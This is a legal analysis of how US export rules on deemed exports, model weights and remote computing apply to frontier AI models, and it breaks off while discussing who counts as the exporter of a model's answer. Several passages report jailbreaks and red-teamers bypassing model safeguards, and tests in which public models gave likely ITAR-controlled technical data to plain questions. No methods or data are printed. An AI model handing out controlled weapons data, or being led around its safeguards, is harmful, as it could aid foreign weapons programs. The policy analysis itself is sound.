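# Foreign access to frontier AI models under US export law, and the dangerous outputs at issue

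## What a deemed export is and which parts of an AI model it could cover

An engineer in the United States who shows a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office has made a deemed export under US law. The law treats the disclosure as a shipment to the colleague's home country, even if the colleague has no plan to leave the United States. The disclosure needs a government license if shipping the design to that country would need one.

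The deemed export rule was developed with blueprints and laboratory work in mind. Lawyers and officials now disagree about how much of a frontier AI model it covers. Frontier models are the most capable systems of their day, and people around the world use them over the internet, while foreign nationals help build them. The disagreement became a practical matter in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could have Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models.

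### The elements of the rule

Two sets of regulations contain a deemed-export rule. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defense articles. An AI company would mostly deal with the EAR, though a model's answer about a missile part could fall under the ITAR.

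The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), the EAR's core text, defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the country. It also covers releasing or otherwise transferring "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country, but expressly excludes object code from this second category. Each of these terms has its own definition, and arguments about AI depend on nearly all of them.

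The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" in section 772.1 as information necessary to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, including a manual, a formula, a drawing or a spoken remark. The definition's list of forms includes "models", but the word appears between diagrams and formulae, where it most naturally means an engineering model. Technology in this sense is information about an item, not the item itself. For example, someone can use a machine tool without learning how to build one.

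The information must also reach somebody. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) lists two ways this can happen: an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, and an oral or written exchange of it. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which produced the current text, explains that a brief look at a piece of equipment is not necessarily a release, because the viewer may learn nothing about how to make it. Theoretical or potential access is not a release either. On that reading, a foreign employee who has the password to a folder of controlled drawings has received nothing until the drawings are on the screen. Some commenters asked BIS to specify in the regulation that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology. BIS declined, saying its intent was already clear, so the distinction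 rests on the word "reveals" and the agency's published explanation of it.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also includes foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. ECRA, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, uses the same test for individuals. Green card holders are therefore not foreign persons, but people on visas are, however long they have lived in the country.

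The exclusion of object code from the deemed export rule bears on how one might classify an AI model. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer executes and people mostly cannot read. Under the EAR, giving a foreign engineer in Boston a controlled program in executable form is not a deemed export, but letting the engineer read its source code is. The exclusion applies only to deemed exports, so sending the same executable file abroad is still an export of software.

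Published information is not subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 excludes technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", except for certain encryption software. Posting it on an open website is enough. One commenter on the June 2015 proposal for the 2016 rule called internet posting a loophole, since a site may be obscure and the posting short-lived, but BIS confirmed that such material is not subject to the regulations. The results of fundamental research are also excluded if researchers in the field ordinarily publish and share such results and the researchers involved have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. Most of what an AI company keeps secret for commercial reasons would fail that test. It is less clear whether an answer that a model composes for a single user counts as published.

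### When a license becomes necessary, and who answers for a mistake

Most deemed exports need no license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, guidance from before 2013, a company needs one only if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license. Even then, a license exception may apply. Much technology is subject to the EAR but not on BIS's Commerce Control List. It is labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

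Whether a license is needed depends on the country as much as the technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the same information might go to a Canadian in Canada with no license, raise a deemed-export question for a South African in the United States, and be wholly off limits for a Russian in Russia. A person's employer can also change the result. In one example from the BIS guidance, an Indian national on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, a US list of restricted parties, joins an American firm's training program. The technology the firm wants to discuss is not controlled for India, but the firm must still apply for a license because BIS treats a transfer to someone still on the organization's staff as a transfer to the organization.

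A firm may employ any foreign national with the right to work. Under the deemed export rule, it may need a license only when it wants to show that person something controlled, though employers sometimes mistake the rule for a limit on hiring. In practice, hiring and disclosure are hard to separate. BIS justifies the review by saying that no method of disclosing technical know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

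Good faith is not a full defense. Just Security describes the civil standard as strict liability, meaning that a company can owe a penalty for an unlicensed export it neither intended nor noticed. According to the article, an AI developer would not automatically be excused if a user got controlled information from its model through a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

Developers would have some basis for arguing that a user who jailbreaks a model is responsible for the release. Under section 734.15(b), a person who causes a release "through use of 'access information' or otherwise" needs the same authorization as an exporter, even when the release is to himself. In BIS's example, someone who hacks into a technology database causes the release, and the unwitting victim is not responsible for it. A user who jailbreaks a model resembles that hacker in some ways, but the database's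 owner sent nothing to anyone, whereas the developer's own system generates the controlled text and delivers it. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI answers when the *Just Security* article appeared, so a cautious company would have to plan for the possibility that it could be held responsible.

### The counterparts in the arms regulations

The ITAR use the term "technical data" where the EAR use "technology". The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article, along with certain classified information and software directly related to defense articles. It excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic marketing descriptions. The public-domain exclusion is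 narrower than its EAR counterpart because, as Just Security points out, the information must have reached the public through listed channels, such as bookstores and public libraries.

The deemed-export clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.50* (2022) is close to the one in the EAR. It treats releasing or otherwise transferring technical data to a foreign person in the United States as an export, but it contains no exception for object code. Software can be technical data, so even if a foreign employee may freely receive an executable program under the EAR, a company cannot assume the same would be true if the program related directly to a weapon.

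The ITAR's definition of release also begins with inspection and oral or written exchange, and *§ 120.56* of the Code of Federal Regulations adds the use of access information to "cause or enable" a foreign person to access, view or possess unencrypted technical data. "Enable" is looser than "reveal". While the two agencies were aligning their definitions, the law firm Akin Gump found an apparent conflict between the ITAR wording and the State Department's historic approach to access. In *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms*, it wanted State to clarify whether it agreed with BIS. BIS's assurance about potential access is therefore safest to rely on where BIS has jurisdiction.

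### One engineer, two nationalities

The regimes differ most over people who have changed countries. An example is an engineer who was born in India as an Indian citizen, later became British, and now works in California on a temporary visa.

Under the EAR, an Indian woman who later became a British citizen counts as British. Section 734.13(b) treats a deemed export as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". That wording was still in a reprint of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) in February 2026. In its guidance on a nearly identical case, BIS reaches the same answer even if she has kept her Indian citizenship, because the last status obtained governs. She would also count as British if she had become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom without naturalizing. She could therefore receive technology without a license if it needs one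 for India but not for Britain. A British citizen who later became Indian would count as Indian. Where someone's status is uncertain, for instance because of a possible link to a missile program, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

Under the ITAR, the same conversation is an export to both countries, because section 120.50(b) counts every country in which the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". Her Indian citizenship would count even if she had given it up decades ago, but a lapsed permanent residency would not. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, draws the same contrast between the two regimes.

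It is less clear whether birthplace alone counts. Suppose the engineer was born in India to British parents and never held Indian citizenship. The current ITAR text relies on citizenship and residency, so it points to Britain alone. The State Department used to consider birthplace as well. *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms* quotes a December 2007 notice in which the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) called country of birth a factor in determining nationality. A DDTC FAQ, archived in 2009, adds that a birthplace different from the country of citizenship raised the question of loyalty, and that the department would consider the license as a possible export to both countries. This normally caused no trouble unless the birth country was proscribed under section 126.1 of the ITAR, in which case officials wanted evidence that the person lacked significant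 ties there. Some compliance offices still give similar advice. Mississippi State University's *What is the difference, between how the EAR and ITAR define foreign* says, without giving a date, that the ITAR take country of origin into account. The current regulation is the better guide, but an employer with a sensitive case would be rash to ignore the old practice.

An employer can usually find out an employee's citizenship and permanent residency. BIS expects the personal details in a license application to come from a résumé or a background check. Even so, foreign "permanent residency" was unclear enough that commenters on the 2015 proposal asked BIS for criteria. In the 2016 final rule, BIS agreed that they had a valid point but deferred the issue as too complex for that rule. The provider of an online AI service often knows far less about its users than an employer knows about its staff.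 It may have only an email address and a payment card, which wouldn't show which of two citizenships a person acquired last.

### Weights, outputs and hosted access

"Exporting an AI model" can refer to at least three things that a control could cover: the model's weights, particular outputs, or hosted access. The legal elements fit each one differently.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and enough computing power can run the model. Inside the United States, the likely foreign recipient is an employee of the AI company, perhaps a researcher on a visa who trains the model or an engineer who maintains the servers. That person receives the model itself. According to Just Security, an adversary with a copy could run it without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to develop a competing system. The Harvard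 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

The prevailing view is that model weights are technology, but the definitions leave room for doubt. Technology is information necessary to make or use an item, and a file of weights looks at least as much like the item itself. Like object code, which the deemed-export clause leaves out, weights do not show a reader how the model works. If BIS were to class weights as executable software, a foreign employee in California could handle them without a deemed export, though sending them to a server abroad would still be an export. A regulator can remove the doubt by placing weights on the control list as technology. A January 2025 rule would have created a control for them, but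 BIS announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. Separately, weights that a developer posts openly for anyone to download and pass on would seem to count as published under section 734.7, which would put them outside the EAR.

Outputs are the text, code or other answers that a model produces. The foreign recipient, who may be a paying customer, an anonymous user of a free website or an employee testing the system, receives a particular piece of information. Release is easy to establish, because an answer on a screen is clearly a written exchange. It is harder to establish that the content is controlled. Most answers contain nothing that any agency controls, but an answer that explained how to build a component of an advanced radar might be technology or technical data. Just Security argues that it would not matter that a machine wrote the answer, because both definitions depend on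 what the information is for, not on who wrote it. A control on outputs therefore requires somebody to judge each answer against lists that experts can take hours to apply, and to know the nationality and location of the person asking.

Hosted access is the use of a model through a website or a programming interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The recipients are customers and anonymous users. A control on hosted access would apply to their ability to query the model, before anyone knows what they will ask or what the model will return.

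Hosted access fits the deemed-export rule least well. Logging in does not reveal the model to a customer, and if the technology at issue is instead some future answer, the customer has at most potential access to it. BIS also told commenters in 2016 that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from two provisions. One restricts help from US persons for missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, and the other forbids servicing an item in connection with a violation. But BIS added that it regulates exports of technology and software "regardless of whether such activities are in connection with a service." A provider could therefore be free to offer a hosted model to foreigners in general and still need a license for a particular answer.

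A deemed export can happen only inside the United States. When a user in Lagos receives a controlled answer or downloads model weights, the relevant clause is the ordinary one covering transmission out of the country, and the user's location matters at least as much as their nationality. The June 2026 order drew on both ideas, so it applied to foreign persons wherever they were.

The deemed-export rule matters most directly to foreign employees of AI developers, who may handle a model's weights, use the model and read its answers in a single working day. According to Just Security, foreign nationals make up a substantial portion of the US AI workforce in key technical fields, and the internal models they work with may be more capable than the public versions and lack their safeguards. A strict deemed-export control on a frontier model would therefore first affect the foreign nationals who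 help build it.

That helps explain why officials have often held back from applying deemed-export rules. In *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast recorded days after the June order (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire said the Biden administration "generally exempted most of the emerging tech controls from deemed export controls" because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. McGuire worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House. His account is one former official's recollection of one administration, and his wording allows for exceptions. But the concern is understandable, because a control on shipments abroad costs a company some foreign sales, while adding a deemed-export rule can also keep some of its staff from their work until licenses arrive.

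The exemption also carries a risk, because it lets a foreign national learn in an American laboratory what the company could not lawfully send to that person's home country. BIS described this kind of transfer in its remark about working side by side. Officials accepted that risk to keep the laboratories staffed. The June 2026 order contained no such exemption, and McGuire presumed that Anthropic's foreign employees had suddenly lost access to the model they worked on.

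## Published rules on model weights and remote computing

The June 2026 order was a letter to one company, and it departed from BIS's published guidance on remote use. For years, that guidance had treated sending hardware, software or technology to a foreigner as an export, but letting the foreigner use it remotely as a service. Two later BIS rules complicate this position. In January 2025, BIS put the weights of the largest closed AI models on its control list, and in November 2026 it restricted the renting of advanced chips to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Neither rule covered a foreign customer's ordinary use of a model running in the United States.

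### The cloud computing opinions

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how the rules apply) that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to its customer, in a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

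Suppose a Brazilian engineer rents an hour on a supercomputer in Virginia, uses it to process her own data, and downloads the result. Shipping the machine to Brazil might require a license, but here it stays in Virginia, and she receives no software and no information about how to build or run a supercomputer.

In 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to deemed exports. It concluded that a cloud provider would not be making a deemed export if foreign nationals it employs to run its network came across a customer's controlled drawings, because the customer is the exporter of its own data. BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014.

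BIS's opinions also dealt with hosted software, which is closer to a hosted AI model. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS did not consider it an export when a company ran commercial or dual-use software on a US server and let people abroad use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

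A hosted AI model easily meets most of those conditions, which is why critics of the June 2026 order cite the opinions. The condition about controlled technology is harder to meet. The Brazilian engineer gets back a calculation on her own data, whereas a model's reply can contain technical information that the user did not supply. If that information is controlled, the opinions do not protect the provider.

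### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, classified the weights of these models as technology rather than software, since the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

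The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months at full speed to reach that threshold. A real training run would take longer, because chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them. A developer can calculate the amount of training computation before anyone has tested what the model can do, but it is an imperfect guide to danger, since a smaller model may be better at a particular hazardous task than a larger one.

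The control covered only closed weights. Weights that a company posted for anyone to download fell outside it, however large the model was. That fits the EAR's general exclusion of published information, and a license requirement would do little about a file already on computers around the world. But it also meant that a developer could publish its weights without a license, even though it needed one to send them privately to a single foreign partner.

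Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes a global licensing requirement for advanced chips and the covered weights, which applied to exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS made license exceptions for destinations it considered safe. Elsewhere, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), license review depended on the destination, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the security measures the recipient agreed to. The entry also had its own foreign direct product rule, a type of rule the United States uses to claim jurisdiction over certain things made abroad with American technology.

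Weights were listed as technology, and a control on technology covers deemed exports unless BIS exempts them. Without an exemption, a laboratory might have needed a license before an Indian or Chinese researcher could handle the weights in California. Chris McGuire recalled that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technology from deemed-export controls, so requiring a license would have gone against that practice.

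4E091 controlled model weights, so it did not apply to a customer in Nairobi who queried a model hosted in Virginia and received only its answers.

The rule affected companies that rented out computing power. Suppose a foreign company rented chips in a US data center, trained a model above the threshold, and downloaded the weights to its own servers abroad. BIS had not made computing power itself an export, but the download would be an export of technology. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that in some cases the cloud provider could have aided and abetted a violation. It advised providers to ask customers whether they intended to export the model, and to apply for a license if one was required.

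### How the Diffusion Rule ended

BIS stopped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and most of its requirements were due to begin on May 15. On May 13, BIS announced it was starting to rescind the rule. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations.

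The repeal came eighteen months later, on November 19, 2026, as part of the remote-access rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule among the provisions removed. Commentators often merge the two events. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), for example, says BIS rescinded the rule in 2025. That is a fair summary of the practical effect, since nobody ever had to comply with the weights control. But when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the EAR still contained an entry for model weights that BIS had said it would not enforce.

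The delay also caused confusion about other controls. The Diffusion Rule had restated some earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear whether those parts were still valid. One open question was whether exporting advanced computing items to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China required a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it does, under a requirement dating from November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule.

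With 4E091 gone, the control list has no entry written for AI model weights. Weights that fit no other entry would be EAR99 and would usually need no license. BIS can still restrict them by other means, such as a letter to one company, but a developer can no longer tell from the published list which models are large enough to be restricted.

### The gap in the chip controls and the Remote Access Security Act

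While the weights control went unenforced, the government turned its attention to rented chips. Since 2022 BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review article points out that the rule did not expressly cover a data center in a third country that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, where chip imports rose sharply. The 2009 opinion supported that view.

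BIS first dealt with remote access as a condition of selling chips. A January 15 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set terms for some chip sales to China, including that the buyer screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS needed no new theory about services to do this, because it can require a seller that needs a license for the chip to accept conditions on the chip's use. A data center that bought its chips without such a license had not agreed to these conditions.

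In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a broader measure in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access within US export controls. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, a report by the Associated Press, quotes him telling Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, and that this gap let China "access our tech through the cloud". According to a congressional description that WilmerHale cites, the bill would expand statutory authority under ECRA to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to "technologies, including AI chips" through cloud computing services.

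That description mentions chips only as an example. If a future control list included a model's software or weights, a law on remote access to listed technologies could give BIS a basis for regulating hosted use of the model. Much would depend on how the final text defined remote access and which foreign users it covered. The bill could affect model developers even though most of the debate has been about data centers.

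The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. According to the Associated Press report, senators were pursuing other measures on chips. One would let Congress review licenses for advanced AI chips, another would have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and a third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the Remote Access Security Act will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

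### The November 2026 remote-access rule

BIS released an interim final rule in mid-November without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026, with public comments due by January 19, 2027. In its press release (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that unusual credit as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule.

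The new section 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control, so whether an item needs a license depends on how it will be used. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the hardware to provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. According to WilmerHale, BIS will presume that an exporter knows of a violation if the foreign data center will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance.

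The threshold is an "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP, of more than 12,000,000. Under BIS's formula, a chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of 750 H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a much lower figure of about 330, but for Nvidia's "more advanced chips". That figure implies a TPP of about 36,000 per chip, which matches Nvidia's newer B200, so the two estimates are consistent.

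That is a small amount of computing for frontier AI. At 16-bit precision, chips totaling 12,000,000 TPP would need more than four years at full speed to do the 10^26 operations that 4E091 used as its cutoff. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a low-volume order of more than twice as much without a license. The threshold is still far more computing than a small business would rent for itself. Companies cannot stay under it by dividing the work among several sites, because BIS adds up the access that covered companies receive across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads.

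A company is covered if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered. A French company with a Chinese engineer is not, because the nationality of employees is irrelevant to the test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the test more broadly, including companies owned or controlled from those countries. The other law firms describe the license test in terms of headquarters and discuss ownership and control as part of the checks that data centers must make on their customers.

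WilmerHale and Jones Day both say that the rule extends to customers who train AI models for covered companies or provide models to them. Without this provision, a covered company could easily avoid the rule by using an intermediary. Suppose an Indian start-up rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. The exporter or operator would need a license if it knew of the arrangement, because the computing is for the Shenzhen company's benefit even though that company never logs in to the data center.

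An exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The definition excludes systems designed or used to generate new content, so a chatbot would not qualify.

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if their supplier reports regularly to BIS. An American developer can therefore put chips in Malaysia more easily than a local company can, but its data center there is still subject to the limits on serving covered companies.

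### Whether BIS had the authority

The argument against BIS relies heavily on the agency's past positions. In 2009, BIS said that computing capacity is a service outside the EAR. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, on what WilmerHale calls the "apparent premise" that the agency needed a change in the statute. Lawler made the same assumption when he introduced the bill. If Congress had to expand ECRA to cover remote access and has not done so, critics can say that BIS has given itself a power that Congress withheld.

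But an agency may support a bill because it wants clearer or wider powers than it already has. The new rule is also narrower than the bill as described, and most of it concerns the movement of hardware. A supplier in California that sells chips to a data center in Malaysia, knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, is making an ordinary export of a controlled item. BIS seems to have solid authority for this part of the rule, because it can make the license depend on the buyer's plans without claiming that renting out computing power is an export.

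Chips already installed abroad are a harder case. Suppose the Malaysian data center bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and takes on a large Chinese customer in 2027. The chips have not moved, but BIS says that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as a transfer within the country, which it can license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can therefore come under a new authorization requirement if the use of their computing capacity changes. This argument treats a new customer as a new use of the chip, which is a plausible reading of an end-use control but comes very close to regulating the service that BIS once said was outside its rules.

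The weakest provision concerns data centers that were serving covered companies before the rule. BIS gives them 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. They have made no new export and may not have changed how their chips are used. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. According to Morrison Foerster, the stated penalty for continuing without a license is that the data center may "face future export restrictions". BIS could probably carry out that threat by refusing later chip shipments, but that does not establish that the existing service is unlawful.

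BIS also says that exporters already needed a license, under section 744.23 of the EAR, to send chips abroad for a data center whose exclusive or primary remote user (more than half of the computing power) was a covered company. It wants companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review article on the toaster mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. BIS can reply that the 2023 rule concerned the export of chips, while the 2009 opinion concerned a service. Companies can answer that BIS did not write in the 2023 text that "for an entity" included remote computing, and that its published advice suggested that it did not.

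The claim that BIS had no statutory authority for the rule is therefore too broad. WilmerHale questions only whether BIS has the power to impose "all aspects of this rule". An operator penalized for chips it already had would have a better chance of winning a challenge than a supplier denied a new export license.

### Ordinary hosted access after the November rule

The November rule changes nothing for a model running in the United States. Its license requirement applies to chips exported to foreign countries, or reexported or transferred there, and chips in a Virginia data center have not been exported. A customer in London or Shanghai can query a model running on those chips without triggering the rule, although other restrictions may apply to the Shanghai customer.

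It is less clear how the rule applies when an American developer runs its model abroad. Suppose the developer rents a data center in Malaysia and sells access to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The developer is a permitted customer of the data center, but it is using the computing power to serve a covered company. "Providing" an AI model could mean only handing over a finished model, or it could also include answering questions through hosted access. The rule does not define remote access, so its text alone does not settle which reading is correct.

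Even on the broader reading, the threshold would probably exclude most ordinary customers. BIS counts the access that covered companies receive, and few of them would use the equivalent of 760 H100s if they only asked a chatbot questions. A very large customer might reach that level, and so might many covered companies using the same data center if BIS added their use together. Attributing a share of the chips to each customer would be hard, because a hosted model's servers may process requests from many users at once.

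The rule also barely addresses foreign persons as individuals. A Chinese citizen who works for a French company can use a US model without triggering it, though the June 2026 order would have barred her from Anthropic's two models without a license. BIS published the rule in November, five months after that order, and did not adopt the order's nationality test. The rule does let BIS send new is-informed letters, which notify a particular company that it needs a license. But that power covers items at risk of ending up in the restricted data centers, and it would not by itself support a letter barring foreign users from a model hosted in the United States.

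## Model outputs as controlled information: the Law Reform Institute tests

The 2025 control on model weights and the 2026 chip rules did not cover a model's answers. According to the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, the agencies can regulate these answers without a new rule, because the EAR and the ITAR already treat some of them as controlled information. On this theory, a US company that delivers a controlled answer to a foreign user is exporting it. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the institute, both former State Department attorneys, make this argument in the Just Security article on model outputs. They also report tests in which publicly available models answered plain questions with information that the ITAR probably control.

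The theory applies to each model output separately. The institute's later article in Just Security, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, says that outputs can be controlled "on a transaction-by-transaction basis".

### How a single answer becomes an export

The argument starts from the definitions of "technology" in the EAR and "technical data" in the ITAR. Both cover information necessary to make or use an item, and neither mentions an author. Just Security concludes that a missile schematic has the same legal status and poses the same proliferation risk whether an engineer drew it, someone photocopied it from a blueprint, or a model generated it.

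Few people dispute this step. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reads the EAR in much the same way, though he says only that the definition "arguably" covers model outputs. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* objects that export rules assume discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, which poorly describes a model that anyone can query at any time. That is a good reason to doubt that the rules will work well, but a weaker reason to think they don't apply, because each reply is a discrete transfer of text to one user.

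The information must also concern something the government controls. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament, explains that export control lists cover items that meet specific technical specifications. Most technical answers fail this test. How a radar calculates distance from the delay of an echo is textbook physics, and the ITAR exclude general principles of that kind. A worked design for a component of a listed military radar is much more likely to qualify. Many answers fall between the two, and the regulations don't specify how detailed a general explanation must be to become technical data.

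The drafters had little reason to consider badly wrong answers. Manufacturers' drawings usually describe things the manufacturers can make, whereas a model may produce a plausible design for something that could never work. It is hard to call such a design "necessary" for building anything. But a reader would still learn a great deal from a mostly sound design with one wrong dimension, so an error alone would not take an answer outside the rules.

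Even the Harvard Law Review essay, which doubts that access to a model is an export, accepts that a provider releases each answer to the user. Two further conditions are harder to meet: the answer must fall outside the exclusions for public information, and someone must count as its exporter.

### What the institute tested

The institute worked with an expert who had done commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC, the State Department's export-control office. These analyses determine whether the State Department's or the Commerce Department's rules govern an item. The tests, which Just Security describes briefly, covered publicly available models from four leading US developers and several categories of the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of defense articles. The questions were straightforward and used no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical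 data in at least one category.

That result could describe a model that gave controlled information in only one category or a model that gave it in all of them, and these would pose very different levels of risk. The article does not report the number of questions or the success rate, so the tests cannot be used to rank the developers or to show whether the problem is growing. The institute calls the tests a proof of concept rather than a benchmark.

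Nobody built anything from the answers to test whether the designs worked. The expert could judge whether an answer looked like technical data, but a convincing description of a component may contain errors that appear only when someone tries to make it. The classification was also a former analyst's opinion of what would likely qualify, and the State Department might disagree.

The institute has not disclosed the categories, to avoid showing readers how to get around the ITAR. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents others from repeating the tests exactly. No outside group appears to have published a replication or rebuttal. The article also does not explain how the expert ruled out a public source for each answer, which matters because an answer that only repeated material in the public domain would not be technical data.

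However, the tests used plain questions, so they probably understate what a determined user could get. Just Security cites research in which professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, bypassed safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time. The tests also predate the models in the June 2026 order. Those newer models may be able to provide more information than the tested ones, although developers may have tightened their safeguards since.

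The tests indicate that four developers had released models that would answer some questions in areas that the ITAR control, and that users did not have to trick the models into answering. The tests provide almost no evidence on whether those answers would have helped a foreign weapons program.

### The outputs at issue

The institute is mostly concerned about future models. Just Security says these might supply information such as specifications for advanced radar, guidance algorithms for precision munitions, semiconductor fabrication techniques and quantum computing processes. Technical data on a munition would fall under the ITAR, while the EAR would usually govern chip fabrication, which is mainly commercial.

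Khawam and Schnabel worry even more about a model that acts as a technical consultant. A stolen drawing shows only one finished design, whereas a capable model could suggest why a copy of it failed, revise the design, and explain the change at the level the user needed. This help also creates a legal difficulty, because a long conversation may contain enough to count as controlled information even though no single message in it does.

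Such a conversation would also be hard for investigators to discover. Shipments, emails and meetings leave traces in several places, while Just Security says prompting a public model leaves little independently discoverable evidence. The provider may have logs, but an investigator would first need a reason to ask for them.

How much a model helps an adversary depends on what the adversary already has. A state with an established missile program has engineers who know more about its missiles than a chatbot does, and it may need help only with a few difficult parts. A smaller program might benefit from much simpler advice. If a Chinese model would give either program the same answer, blocking the American model would achieve little. The institute accepts that the government must consider comparable foreign models.

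### Who exports the answer

Suppose an engineer in Johannesburg types a question into a chatbot, and a model on a server in Virginia generates an answer containing controlled technology. Liability falls on the exporter, whom the EAR define as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States".

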